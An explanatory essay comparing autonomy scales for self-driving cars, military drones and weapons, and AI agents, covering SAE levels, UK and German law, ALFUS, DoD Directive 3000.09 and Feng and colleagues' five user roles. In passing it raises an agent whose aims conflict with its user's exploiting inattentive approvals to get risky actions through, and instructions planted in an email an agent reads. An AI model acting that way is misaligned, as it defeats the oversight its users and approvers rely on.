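| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A legal self-driving test, and whether there is a user-in-charge | Authorised company, user-in-charge or licensed operator |

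Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the rules as amended in June 2025, companies must report a crash involving a Level 2 feature if someone dies or goes to hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflates. For Levels 3 to 5, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle is towed away, and less serious ones with property damage above $1,000. The level a manufacturer chooses can therefore determine whether a minor crash appears in federal data.

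This makes it hard to use crash counts to compare the safety of the two groups. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars in four cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. But the institute also concluded that the federal monitoring system needs improvement.

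California's DMV counts a vehicle as autonomous only if its system is Level 3, 4 or 5. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and use by the public. To test without a driver, a company must certify that the car is Level 4 or 5, since a Level 3 system by definition relies on a person for the fallback. Besides the level, companies must specify the ODD, and to offer the cars to the public they must show that the automation cannot operate outside it.

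California's legislature had already dealt with the handover problem in 2012 without mentioning levels. Under its law, an autonomous car must alert its operator when the technology fails, and must be able to come to a complete stop if the operator does not take control. This is close to the design that Inagaki and Sheridan later favoured. Under a newer law, in effect since July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance if a car breaks a traffic rule while its autonomous technology is engaged.

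### Legal duties that depend on who must respond

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries outside the US apply, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. UN officials presented it in 2020 as the first binding international rule on Level 3, but manufacturers get approval by meeting specific requirements rather than by claiming a level. The system must perform the whole driving task, check that the driver is belted in and available, and ask the driver to take over in good time. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk, no sooner than ten seconds after the request. J3016 does not require a Level 3 car to deal with an unresponsive driver.

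German law uses words instead of SAE's numbers, and they are easy to mistranslate. The 2017 amendments to the Road Traffic Act cover "highly or fully automated" driving. BASt's "highly automated" corresponds roughly to SAE's Level 3, whereas SAE uses "high driving automation" for Level 4. Under the German law, a person who switches on a highly or fully automated system is still the driver. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay, both when the system issues a request and when conditions are obviously no longer suitable.

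A further amendment in 2021 allows cars without a driver in approved operating areas. The law requires a technical supervisor instead, a person who can shut the vehicle down remotely. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor can approve or reject. The car may therefore do most of its driving alone, but it needs a person's approval for particular actions. J3016 describes a similar role, the remote assistant, who might tell a stopped car that the object ahead is only an empty bag. A Level 4 feature that receives such approval or advice remains at Level 4, because the car still does the driving.

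The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use SAE's levels. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker designed a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A supervised system therefore cannot pass, however well it drives. Unlike SAE, the UK government must assess the vehicle's ability as well as its maker's intent before authorising it. The authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the feature may be used, so the ODD becomes a legal limit.

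The Act divides responsibility according to who is available to take over. Every authorised vehicle needs a company that answers for how it drives. If a self-driving feature needs someone who can take control, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while it is on. The law protects that person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but not for failing to insure it or keep it roadworthy. The protection ends if the car signals a handover and the allotted time runs out, but the car must still be able to deal safely with a user who has not responded. A licensed operator oversees the vehicle on journeys with no user-in-charge. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested these rules.

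These laws support Kim and colleagues' finding that policymakers often start from the levels when they write rules, then move to specific features and requirements. The level number alone is enough to decide which crashes a company must report. But to decide whether someone may read a newspaper at the wheel, or who pays for a mistake, lawmakers had to specify who must respond, how quickly, and what the car does if that person fails to respond.

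### Why the scale works for cars, and what an AI agent lacks

J3016 classifies one task, driving. SAE could list the parts of that task once and apply the list to every car, because every car has to steer, control its speed and respond to traffic. The list excludes choosing the destination, which a person usually does. A general-purpose agent has no such list, because each new job may need different actions. It also makes choices that resemble choosing a destination. For example, the office agent's user asked for a budget report, and the agent has to work out whether paying the overdue invoice is part of that job.

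A car also has only one driver at a time, whether a person or a system. SAE defines the human roles so that they do not overlap, and a car's features take over from each other in sequence, so only one level applies at any moment. The office agent, by contrast, has several permissions in force at once, with different approvers for different actions, so who is in control depends on the action.

The third condition is a bounded setting, which agents can also have. Developers can restrict an agent to certain folders and websites and cap its spending, much as a manufacturer restricts a feature to motorways in daylight. But the agent may still encounter unexpected content within those limits, such as an email in a permitted inbox that contains an unusual request or an instruction planted by an attacker. Cars also encounter unexpected conditions, but SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to recognise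 when they are about to leave their ODD. An agent may have no comparable signal that a message falls outside the conditions its developers planned for.

Finally, a car has a recognised fallback, which is to stop somewhere safe. An office agent can often stop more easily, because a half-finished report is not a hazard in the way a stopped car can be. Stopping is less useful once the agent has sent half of a batch of payments, because that money has gone and the remaining suppliers are still waiting. What counts as a safe stop depends on the agent's current action, so its designers would need to plan separate fallbacks for reading files, sending messages and making payments.

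## Military autonomy: numbered scales, the advice to drop them, and weapons policy

Driving is one task, but a military drone may fly itself, search for vehicles and send back pictures at once, with people and software sharing each task differently. US military engineers began rating the autonomy of such systems on numbered scales in the early 2000s, but by 2012 the Pentagon's advisers wanted them to stop using the scales.

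In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory presented an influential autonomy scale for unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), or drones, in a paper titled "Metrics, Schmetrics! How the Heck do you Determine a UAV's Autonomy Anyway?" The paper appears in *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems*, the proceedings of a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

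Clough's autonomous control levels run from 0 to 10. At Level 0 a person flies the drone by remote control, and at Level 1 the drone follows a plan loaded before take-off. At Level 4 it adapts to faults and unexpected events. Levels 5 and 6 add coordination among several drones, Levels 7 to 9 concern how well the drones understand the battlefield, and Level 10 is full autonomy. A drone that works alone but has excellent judgement has no obvious place on this scale. Osmani's objection to the usual ladder for coding agents also applies here.

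Clough's chart described each level separately for observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the four steps in a well-known model of combat decisions. A drone could therefore be at a higher level for observing than for deciding. Notes from another NIST workshop describe a similar tool, with a scale from 1 to 8 for each step. Managers preferred a single number, as in "my vehicle is a 5", but developers resisted combining the scores.

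### Scoring one drone on three scales

In 2003 NIST brought together US government agencies, and later their contractors, to agree on common measures. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the results of 17 workshops. ALFUS has separate scores for mission complexity, environmental complexity and the system's independence from people.

The framework uses three scores because a washing machine would score high on human independence, since it needs no help during a wash, even though its job and surroundings are simple. Huang and colleagues use "autonomy level" only for human independence and treat the other two scores as its context, much as SAE pairs a driving level with an operational design domain. The table condenses their reference descriptions for five of the scores.

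| Score | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Several teams together, all planning in real time | Fewest workable options, greatest change and risk | Almost no human interaction |
| 7 | Team missions, much planning in real time | Few workable options, complex and hostile | Person sets strategic goals, busy 6–35% of the time |
| 4 | One vehicle, some planning in real time | Some workable options, changing but simple | Person sets tactical goals and approves decisions, busy 36–65% of the time |
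| 1 | Single skills | Many workable options, static and simple | Person decides and sets waypoints, busy 66–95% of the time |
| 0 | The simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

Suppose a drone inspects a valley road before a convoy uses it. The valley is quiet, but the weather keeps changing, so the drone sometimes has to plan a new route. Its operator sets the overall goal and spends 20% of the flight interacting with the drone. Mission and environment each score 4, and human independence scores 7.

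The next day the drone inspects a similar road in a valley where the enemy has missiles and radio jammers. The environment now scores 7. The operator approves the drone's decisions and is busy for half the flight, so human independence falls to 4. On the third day the drone joins a team that searches several roads in a quiet area. The mission scores 7, and the operator is again busy for half the flight.

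| Flight | Mission | Environment | Human independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet valley | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Defended valley | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Team search | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The average is 5 every time. A commander who saw only that number would not know which flight faced missiles or how many operators to send. One operator could in principle handle five drones if each took 20% of the operator's time, but only two if each took 50%, as long as the drones never needed attention at the same moment.

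Weights don't solve the problem. If human independence counts double, the quiet valley scores (4 + 4 + 2 × 7)/4 = 5.5, while the defended valley and the team search still tie at 4.75. If the environment counts double, the defended valley scores highest. The ranking then depends on what the person choosing the weights cares about.

Huang and colleagues raised the same problem with three designs that scored (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and independence. Each set of scores adds up to 15. Huang and colleagues left open whether the total was useful, but the group generally thought a single index was an oversimplification.

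Some information disappears even before anyone combines the three scores, because each one is usually a weighted average of many smaller measures. A drone that cannot recognise what it sees cannot carry out complicated tactics, however good its tactical software is. Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of the two scores in such a case. Their arithmetic also needed work. In one example, a task has scores of 6 and 8 with weights of 1 and 1.2, which gives

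(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2)/2 = 7.8.

The calculation divides by the number of measures, 2, instead of the total weight, 2.2, so two perfect 10s would produce an 11. The group had not yet decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

The environment was especially hard to measure. One proposal was to divide the number of moves a vehicle could make by the number that would serve its mission. In an open field every move works, so the complexity is 1. If only two of eight directions are passable, the complexity is 4, and if none are, it is infinite. But a railway line and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, although the tunnel is much harder to get through, so the group proposed a separate rating for difficulty. Many other measures in the 2007 document have no agreed scale, so two teams could score the same drone differently. ALFUS is more useful as a list of things to report about a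 drone than as a way to compare drones from different programmes.

### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US secretary of defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy. It objected to levels as a guide for designing systems. The board wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and complained that they were neglecting proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing.

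The main reason was that a drone performs several functions at once, and a person may control some of them while software handles others. For example, the drone may fly itself between waypoints while an operator steers its camera. The division of work also changes during a mission, such as when the drone finishes its search and begins to land. A drone can therefore be at several levels at once, and those levels can change during the flight.

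The board also thought the armed forces had misread Sheridan's ten levels. Sheridan meant them to describe how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given time, but military planners had turned them into a roadmap in which each new drone should reach a higher level than the last. As a result, money and attention went to what the computer could do rather than to the displays and controls that people needed to work with it. According to the board, the resulting designs performed badly in unexpected situations and needed extra staff to compensate.

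In place of levels, the board proposed that designers examine each system from three angles:

- **Who uses it.** A vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions, and software can help each of them to a different extent.
- **When they use it.** Planning, take-off, the main part of the mission and landing each call for their own division of work.
- **What it costs elsewhere.** More autonomy in one place can cause trouble in another, so designers should look at five trade-offs, such as efficiency in expected conditions against the ability to adapt to unexpected ones.

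For the drone inspecting the road, a designer might have the software plan the route before take-off and let the team leader approve any change during the flight. The designer would then ask what happens if the weather changes faster than the team leader can respond. A team using a numbered scale might simply aim for Level 4 instead.

The board illustrated the trade-offs with the Predator, a drone that the US used heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan. Planners had expected to keep 20 surveillance patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock. A single patrol could need 170 people to support it. The Predator collected so much data that the number of analysts had to rise by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. People still handled the take-offs and landings, although automating them could have reduced costs.

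These examples are good evidence that an "unmanned" aircraft can need many people, but weaker evidence against levels. The board did not show that anyone had designed the Predator around a level or that a different framework would have avoided the staffing problem. The board's strongest argument is that one number cannot describe several functions when the work is divided differently in each. The new framework also has a drawback for anyone who must write a rule or compare bids, because it produces design questions that two competent teams could answer in ways that are hard to compare.

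The study prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, to attack the idea of levels more broadly. Their seven myths are that:

1. autonomy has only one dimension
2. clearly separate levels of autonomy exist
3. autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine
4. "autonomous" systems are fully autonomous
5. full autonomy removes the need to work with people
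6. more autonomous machines simply replace people or multiply what they can do
7. full autonomy is possible and always desirable

Bradshaw and colleagues answer the first myth by distinguishing self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. This is close to the distinction between capability and autonomy. A drone that cannot land reliably but has permission to try is dangerous, and ExxonMobil's limit on permission is meant to rule out the same combination in AI agents.

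The article is not fully independent support for the board's view, because one of its four authors, David Woods, had written several of the works the board cited. But other evidence supports the point about staffing. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) noted that operators of automated equipment take on the extra job of monitoring it, and rejected the belief that automation reduces the need for staff and training.

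Levels of autonomy remained in use after the board advised dropping them. Air & Space Forces Magazine discussed the board's study but still called the Predator "a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems", the roadmap thinking the board wanted to end. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon research briefing, repeated the board's recommendation to use the three angles. The U.S. Air Force also described a future in which people and machines pass control of individual tasks and functions back and forth. Yet several competing scales for aircraft were in circulation when the aviation writer Newman (2020) called levels of autonomy "unsound" in *Coming to Terms*.

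Part of the reason may be that people still had no shared definition to replace the numbered scales. The Mitchell Institute, a US air power research group, defined autonomy in *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022) as the ability to direct oneself independently and adaptively, and took this to imply some machine learning. The Defense Science Board had counted any function that people delegate to a machine as autonomous. An autopilot that holds a fixed course is autonomous under the board's definition but not under the Mitchell Institute's.

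### Weapons sorted by who selects the target

In November 2012, four months after the board's study, the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive has no numbered levels. It sorts weapons by who selects the targets and whether an operator can stop an attack. The department revised it in January 2023, and the categories in that version are as follows:

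| Category | Operator's role | Special senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets that the weapon will attack | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop the weapon after it selects a target | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous without such supervision | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Required, except for non-lethal, non-physical attacks on equipment, such as jamming |

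Strictly speaking, operator-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon. The exceptions for them include defending crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapon does not select people as targets. This exception is a practical concession because a crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile.

An operator must select what a semi-autonomous weapon attacks, but the weapon can find possible targets, rank them, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target. Missiles that begin looking for their target only after launch still count as semi-autonomous if operators use tactics that make it likely the missile will find only the target they chose. The category therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. The same missile would be much harder to call semi-autonomous if they fired it into a wide area to attack whatever it found.

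A weapon that needs the special review goes to senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces can use it. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or prompt the operator for further instructions if it cannot. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Every weapon, whatever its category, must also undergo legal review and allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

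The directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does. A later Defense Science Board study made this point and added that such weapons would need a much more rigorous review than others, as C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reported. A weapon's category determines which procedure officials follow, but they still have to judge the particular weapon.

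### In, on and out of the loop

Many people describe these categories as having a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Engineers had long used "in the loop" for a person who is part of a control process, such as a pilot who reads the instruments and corrects the aircraft's course. In a 2009 plan for drones, the US Air Force predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring decisions as machines carried them out. Human Rights Watch helped to popularise all three terms in *Losing Humanity*, a report published two days before the directive. In its usage, a weapon with a human in the loop attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself, but a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks without human input or interaction. Some civilian guidance on AI agents has since borrowed the terms.

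They match the directive only roughly. Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on which decision one means. Someone who launches a homing missile at a chosen ship is in the loop when selecting the target, but may be unable to call the missile back.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for and three voted against a General Assembly resolution supporting further talks. Many countries want a binding treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, and the UN secretary-general called for one by 2026. The US and Russia, among others, have resisted a new treaty. The convention's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement in time for the 2026 review conference. Because the group works by consensus, a single country can block a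 text that most others support.

### Aegis and the choice of a setting for each threat

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, argues that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the human's role, the machine's complexity and the task it performs. A toaster and a landmine are both simple machines that work without further human involvement once someone has set them, but the landmine is far more dangerous because of its task. A chess program is much more complex than a landmine but can do much less harm. "Out of the loop" describes only the human's role, so it applies equally to the toaster, the landmine and the chess program.

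The human's role can also vary within one weapon system. Aegis is a system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers that uses radar, computers and missiles to defend against air and missile attack. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes four settings:

| Setting | What the crew does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Carries out each attack directly |
| Semi-Auto | Decides whether to fire, after the system automates part of the process |
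| Auto SM | Takes a final action to fire, after the system automates more of the process |
| Auto-Special | Can stop the system, which otherwise fires at any threat that meets set criteria |

Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop. Despite its name, Auto SM still requires a person to act before the ship launches a missile.

The crew can write rules that apply different settings to different threats, based on features such as speed, altitude and direction. For example, a ship could use Auto-Special for fast, low-flying missiles heading towards it and Manual for all aircraft. If a missile and an aircraft approached together, Aegis could fire at the missile unless someone stopped it, but would wait for the crew to act against the aircraft. No single level describes the ship's defences at that moment, so a description has to give the human role for each type of threat, as the crew's rules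 do.

An office could set an AI agent's permissions in a similar way, letting it make small payments to known suppliers automatically but requiring approval for everything else. The comparison is imperfect because radar can measure a missile's speed and direction, whereas the agent may have to work out from an email whether a payment is legitimate. A rule about a payment's purpose would be harder to apply than one about its amount because it would depend on the agent's judgement.

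Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee a good decision either. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Aegis system's data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain, who believed it was an attacking fighter, ordered the crew to fire.

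## The five user roles proposed for AI agents

The US weapons directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. In 2025, Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington built a scale for AI agents on a similar idea. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Lassiter and Bent contrast it with an earlier scale that names the AI's role, where the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user.

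Feng and colleagues also proposed a certificate that would state an agent's maximum level, and a test to find out what its level is.

### Autonomy as a design decision

The scale depends on the claim that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Feng and colleagues accept that capability and environment influence autonomy, but argue that a more capable model need not be more autonomous.

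Usage data give this some support. Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, but if capability alone had set the pace, it would have jumped when new models were released. Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Turn length is a rough measure, because a faster model finishes sooner and a harder task takes longer. Part of the change also probably came from users learning to trust the product rather than from its developers, which complicates the claim.

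*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* adopts the five levels but argues that designers in regulated fields must consider an agent's tools when choosing its level. A person who checks less can correct fewer errors, so an agent that works alone should have tools it can use reliably. For example, an agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page could run at Level 5, because it cannot change any official record. An agent that files contracts by itself would be much harder to justify. Developers can still set autonomy and tools separately, as originally claimed, but many of the combinations would be unwise.

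*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating agents that companies build for themselves, uses the five levels to describe autonomy and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. If a company applied that rule without considering each agent's tools, an unsupervised calculator would need stricter controls than an agent that makes payments with approval.

### One request at five levels

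Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with a single agent. It can operate a computer's graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the computer with its user. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

**At Level 1, the user is an operator** who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and suggests code when the user starts to chart downloaded data. It does not decide which sources to trust.

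At level 2, the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly. They divide the work, with the agent reading and summarising reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's work at any time, for instance if it starts to invent references.

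**At Level 3, the user is a consultant.** The agent plans and carries out most of the work, and the user gives advice. For example, if the user asks to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent rewrites the plan. The agent also asks which topics deserve a closer look and checks its references with the user. The user can pause the agent and request changes but cannot take over.

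At **Level 4**, the user is an approver. Before the work starts, the user can list actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows its plan but does not wait for comments. It picks the datasets itself and stops only when an analysis tool requires an access key. If the user has no key, it finds another method. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm an informal format with bullet points. A Level 3 agent might instead ask what kind of report the user wants.

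**At Level 5, the user is an observer.** The agent turns the original request into a finished report, with code and charts, and works around any obstacle by itself. The user can read the activity log and shut the agent down, but cannot answer questions or redirect it.

| Level | User's role | When the user takes part | Controls the design must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Throughout, directing the work | Planning by the user; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
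| 2 | Collaborator | Throughout, sharing the work | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | When the agent needs expertise or preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | When the agent is blocked or needs a sign-off | Requests for approval, on conditions the user can change |
| 5 | Observer | Only to watch or shut the agent down | An emergency off switch |

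A higher level is not meant to be better. Level 1 suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, Level 2 suits tasks that the user wants to learn, and Level 4 suits work with many small decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may usually outweigh the benefits, but they see a case for it in a sealed test environment, or where the material is so complex that human involvement would add errors.

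The example shows that one model with one set of tools can work at all five levels. It is an easy case, though, because the agent does almost nothing but read, calculate and draft. The office agent described earlier also sends emails and pays invoices, so it matters much more which actions it asks the user about.

The roles also combine how often the agent asks for input with whether the user can step in unasked, although the two can vary independently. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, often let it run without approving anything, which resembles Level 5, but they still interrupt it. The most common reason for interruptions, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which an observer, the user role at Level 5, cannot do. Collaborators can step in whenever they like, but they also share the planning and the work. A user who delegates everything but can still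 intervene doesn't clearly fit any of the five roles, although Anthropic regards being able to intervene when it matters as the core of effective oversight.

### Which actions a Level 4 agent asks about

A Level 4 agent contacts its user when it cannot get past a failure, when it lacks a password or key, or when it is about to do something consequential. The definition does not specify which actions are consequential. Paying an overdue invoice surely is, but people could disagree about emailing a draft report to colleagues.

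Feng and colleagues partly answer this by letting users set the conditions before the agent starts. This is sensible because an office knows better than a developer which of its emails are sensitive. But an agent's level is then not very informative without the user's list of conditions, since two Level 4 agents may treat the same payment differently. The agent also has to judge anything the user forgot to list, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult to do reliably. They leave two related problems open. Users may approve requests without reading them, and an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit that inattention to get risky actions approved.

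In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it can recognise some of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Most of its stops were unlike those of a Level 4 agent. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them, but requested missing credentials in only 12% and sought approval in 11%.

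*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* makes the definition more precise by separating two kinds of pause. A checkpoint is a pause at a preset step, however confident the agent is. An escalation is a pause that the agent starts, for example because its instructions conflict. Level 4 includes both, but an auditor can see only the checkpoints in advance, since an escalation depends on the agent noticing a problem. The office could put a checkpoint before every payment and rely on escalation for invoices that look odd.

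The same work grades an agent's possible actions on a second five-level scale. The fourth level covers changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft record, and the fifth covers those that are hard to undo, such as payments and final filings. An office could define "consequential" as anything at the fifth level. That would settle most cases in advance, but it would miss an agent opening confidential salary files, which may need someone's permission even though it changes nothing.

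### Who counts as the user

The "user" on this scale is whoever issues the request, human or AI, so a low level does not guarantee that a person is involved. In Feng and colleagues' example, a chatbot that passes someone's medical question to a specialised medical agent becomes that agent's user.

The definition is useful because it gives every agent in a large system its own level. Someone who wants to know how much a human is involved can start with the agent the human deals with directly. If the chatbot is at Level 5, the human is only an observer, whatever the medical agent's level. But this works only for a reader who can see the whole chain. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* instead treats replacing a person with a sub-agent as an increase in autonomy.

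The definition can also leave out someone whose approval the agent needs. In the office example, an employee asks for the budget report, but the manager who holds the budget has to approve the payment. Because the manager did not issue the request, this approval does not count as user involvement. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) makes a broader objection, that the person who works with an AI system is not always the one who chose its autonomy level, benefits from it or answers for the consequences. A fuller description would name the approver as well as the user's role, much as German law requires a technical supervisor for a driverless car.

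### Certificates for a maximum level

An autonomy certificate would be a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. A third party would issue it. This could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluation group METR, or a company.

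To get a certificate, a developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in stated conditions. In the autonomy case, the developer would argue, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes to the agent or the case.

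Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. Feng and colleagues point out that a team of only Level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would wait for instructions. A team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. Safety testers could also use certificates to decide what to examine. For Levels 4 and 5, they could focus on long-term planning, and for Levels 2 and 3, on how the agent decides when to ask the user.

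A certificate resembles SAE's practice of stating a driving level with its operational design domain. But car owners rarely change their cars' sensors, while users of a general-purpose agent can connect a new tool in minutes. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 products and found that 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and nine let users choose among models from different providers. Any such change could invalidate a certificate. If the office connected its agent to a calendar in March and to its accounting software in May, then switched models in June, it could need three renewals in four months.

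Feng and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested a faster procedure for minor updates. That could work for a company that controls its own agent and updates it a few times a year. It helps less when customers make the changes, because the developer cannot argue a case about tools it doesn't know about. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as joint products of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributes.

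An issuer could avoid constant renewals by certifying every configuration the product allows, but it would then have to certify the highest level that any of them reaches. If a single setting lets the agent run without asking anyone, the issuer would have to certify the product at Level 5, even for an office that never uses that setting. Kevin Feng, the first author of the scale, also co-authored the survey by Staufer and colleagues, which gives products a range of levels where necessary. A range conveys more than a maximum, but the office still could not tell from it which actions fall at which end.

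Later certification proposals put more weight on the conditions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would certify an "operational envelope" that sets out the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about and the rules it must follow. A run complies only if every step does. The autonomy level has the smaller role of setting the number of test scenarios and the pass mark, both of which rise with the level.

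*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes checking certified agents continuously against live data, so that a change in behaviour could trigger recertification. This fits Anthropic's view that tests before release cannot fully capture how autonomous an agent will be in use. But the proposal does not formally specify how to renew or revoke certificates, or what an agent should do if its certificate is suspended during a task, such as halfway through a batch of payments.

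### Finding the level by adding help

Developers would need some way to find out which level to claim. Ordinary benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent completes alone, and inspecting its code does not show how it interacts with people. Feng and colleagues therefore sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which a human or another AI stands by to help:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its results reach a chosen threshold *T*, it is at Level 5.
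2. If not, the helper adds the kind of involvement typical of Level 4, such as approvals, and the agent tries again. The helper adds more in each round until the agent reaches *T*.
3. The evaluator reads the level off a log of the help that the agent had in the successful round.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 office tasks and *T* is a completion rate of 80%, or 16 tasks.

| Round | Help available | Tasks completed | Completion rate |
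|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 | 55% |
| 2 | Approvals and passwords | 14 | 70% |
| 3 | Approvals, passwords and advice | 17 | 85% |

The agent first reaches the threshold in round 3, so it is at Level 3. An evaluator who guessed the level could start with round 3 and then try the round with less help, which would take two rounds instead of three. The result depends heavily on the threshold *T*. At 70% the same agent would be at Level 4, and at 50% it would be at Level 5.

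A more serious problem is that the test seems to measure capability, which the scale was meant to leave out. If the developer installs a better model and the agent then completes 17 tasks without help, it moves from Level 3 to Level 5, even though the rules about when it must ask are the same.

Feng and colleagues could answer that the test is supposed to measure the help an agent requests, and that its results would reflect strict approval rules. Suppose the agent cannot send an email without approval and six of the 20 tasks require one. With nobody there to approve, it can complete at most 14 tasks, or 70%, however good the model is, so it cannot get Level 5. This answer holds only if enough of the tasks require restricted actions. If just three tasks required an email, the agent could complete 17 and be rated Level 5 despite its strict rule.

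The opposite error is more dangerous. A weak agent that never asks for help could fail alone, then pass in round 3 after the helper steps in with advice. This result suggests Level 3, but in an office with no helper, the agent would carry on and make its mistakes unsupervised. Feng and colleagues describe the helper as assisting "when requested", but their procedure has the helper do more after each failure. If evaluators gave help only on request, this agent would fail every round and get no level, which would be a more useful warning than a Level 3 rating.

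The distinction matters for certificates because a certificate has to establish that an agent will not act above Level 3, while an assisted evaluation can show only that the agent does not succeed often enough above that level. An agent that is bad at making payments alone may still make them. The autonomy case is supposed to supply the missing evidence, but Feng and colleagues do not describe a test that would produce it.

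*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) complains that autonomy remains vaguely defined and measured despite their framework, and offers a formula:

autonomy = max { *k* : *SR*(*k*) ≥ *H* }.

Here *k* is a task's complexity, roughly the number of distinct steps in it, *SR*(*k*) is the agent's success rate on tasks of that complexity, and *H* is the success rate the user requires. If an agent completes 95% of two-step tasks, 84% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks, and *H* is 80%, its autonomy is 4. A user with a six-step task should then split it into smaller ones. Unlike assisted evaluation, which varies the help given on the same tasks, this measure varies the tasks and gives no help. The result is explicitly called a "capability boundary", and it does not show whether the agent will ask before sending an email.

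In the most direct published reply, Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil praise the five roles for clearly describing what people do, but object that the scale gives no procedure for assessing an agent's capability or for weighing the consequences of giving it a particular level. They address this gap with separate ratings for capability and permission. The result of an assisted evaluation would fit best as evidence for the capability rating. They tried both ratings on a data engineering agent already in use at the company, rating its capability high and deliberately holding it to a lower level of permission.

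## Other AI agent scales, applied to the same agents

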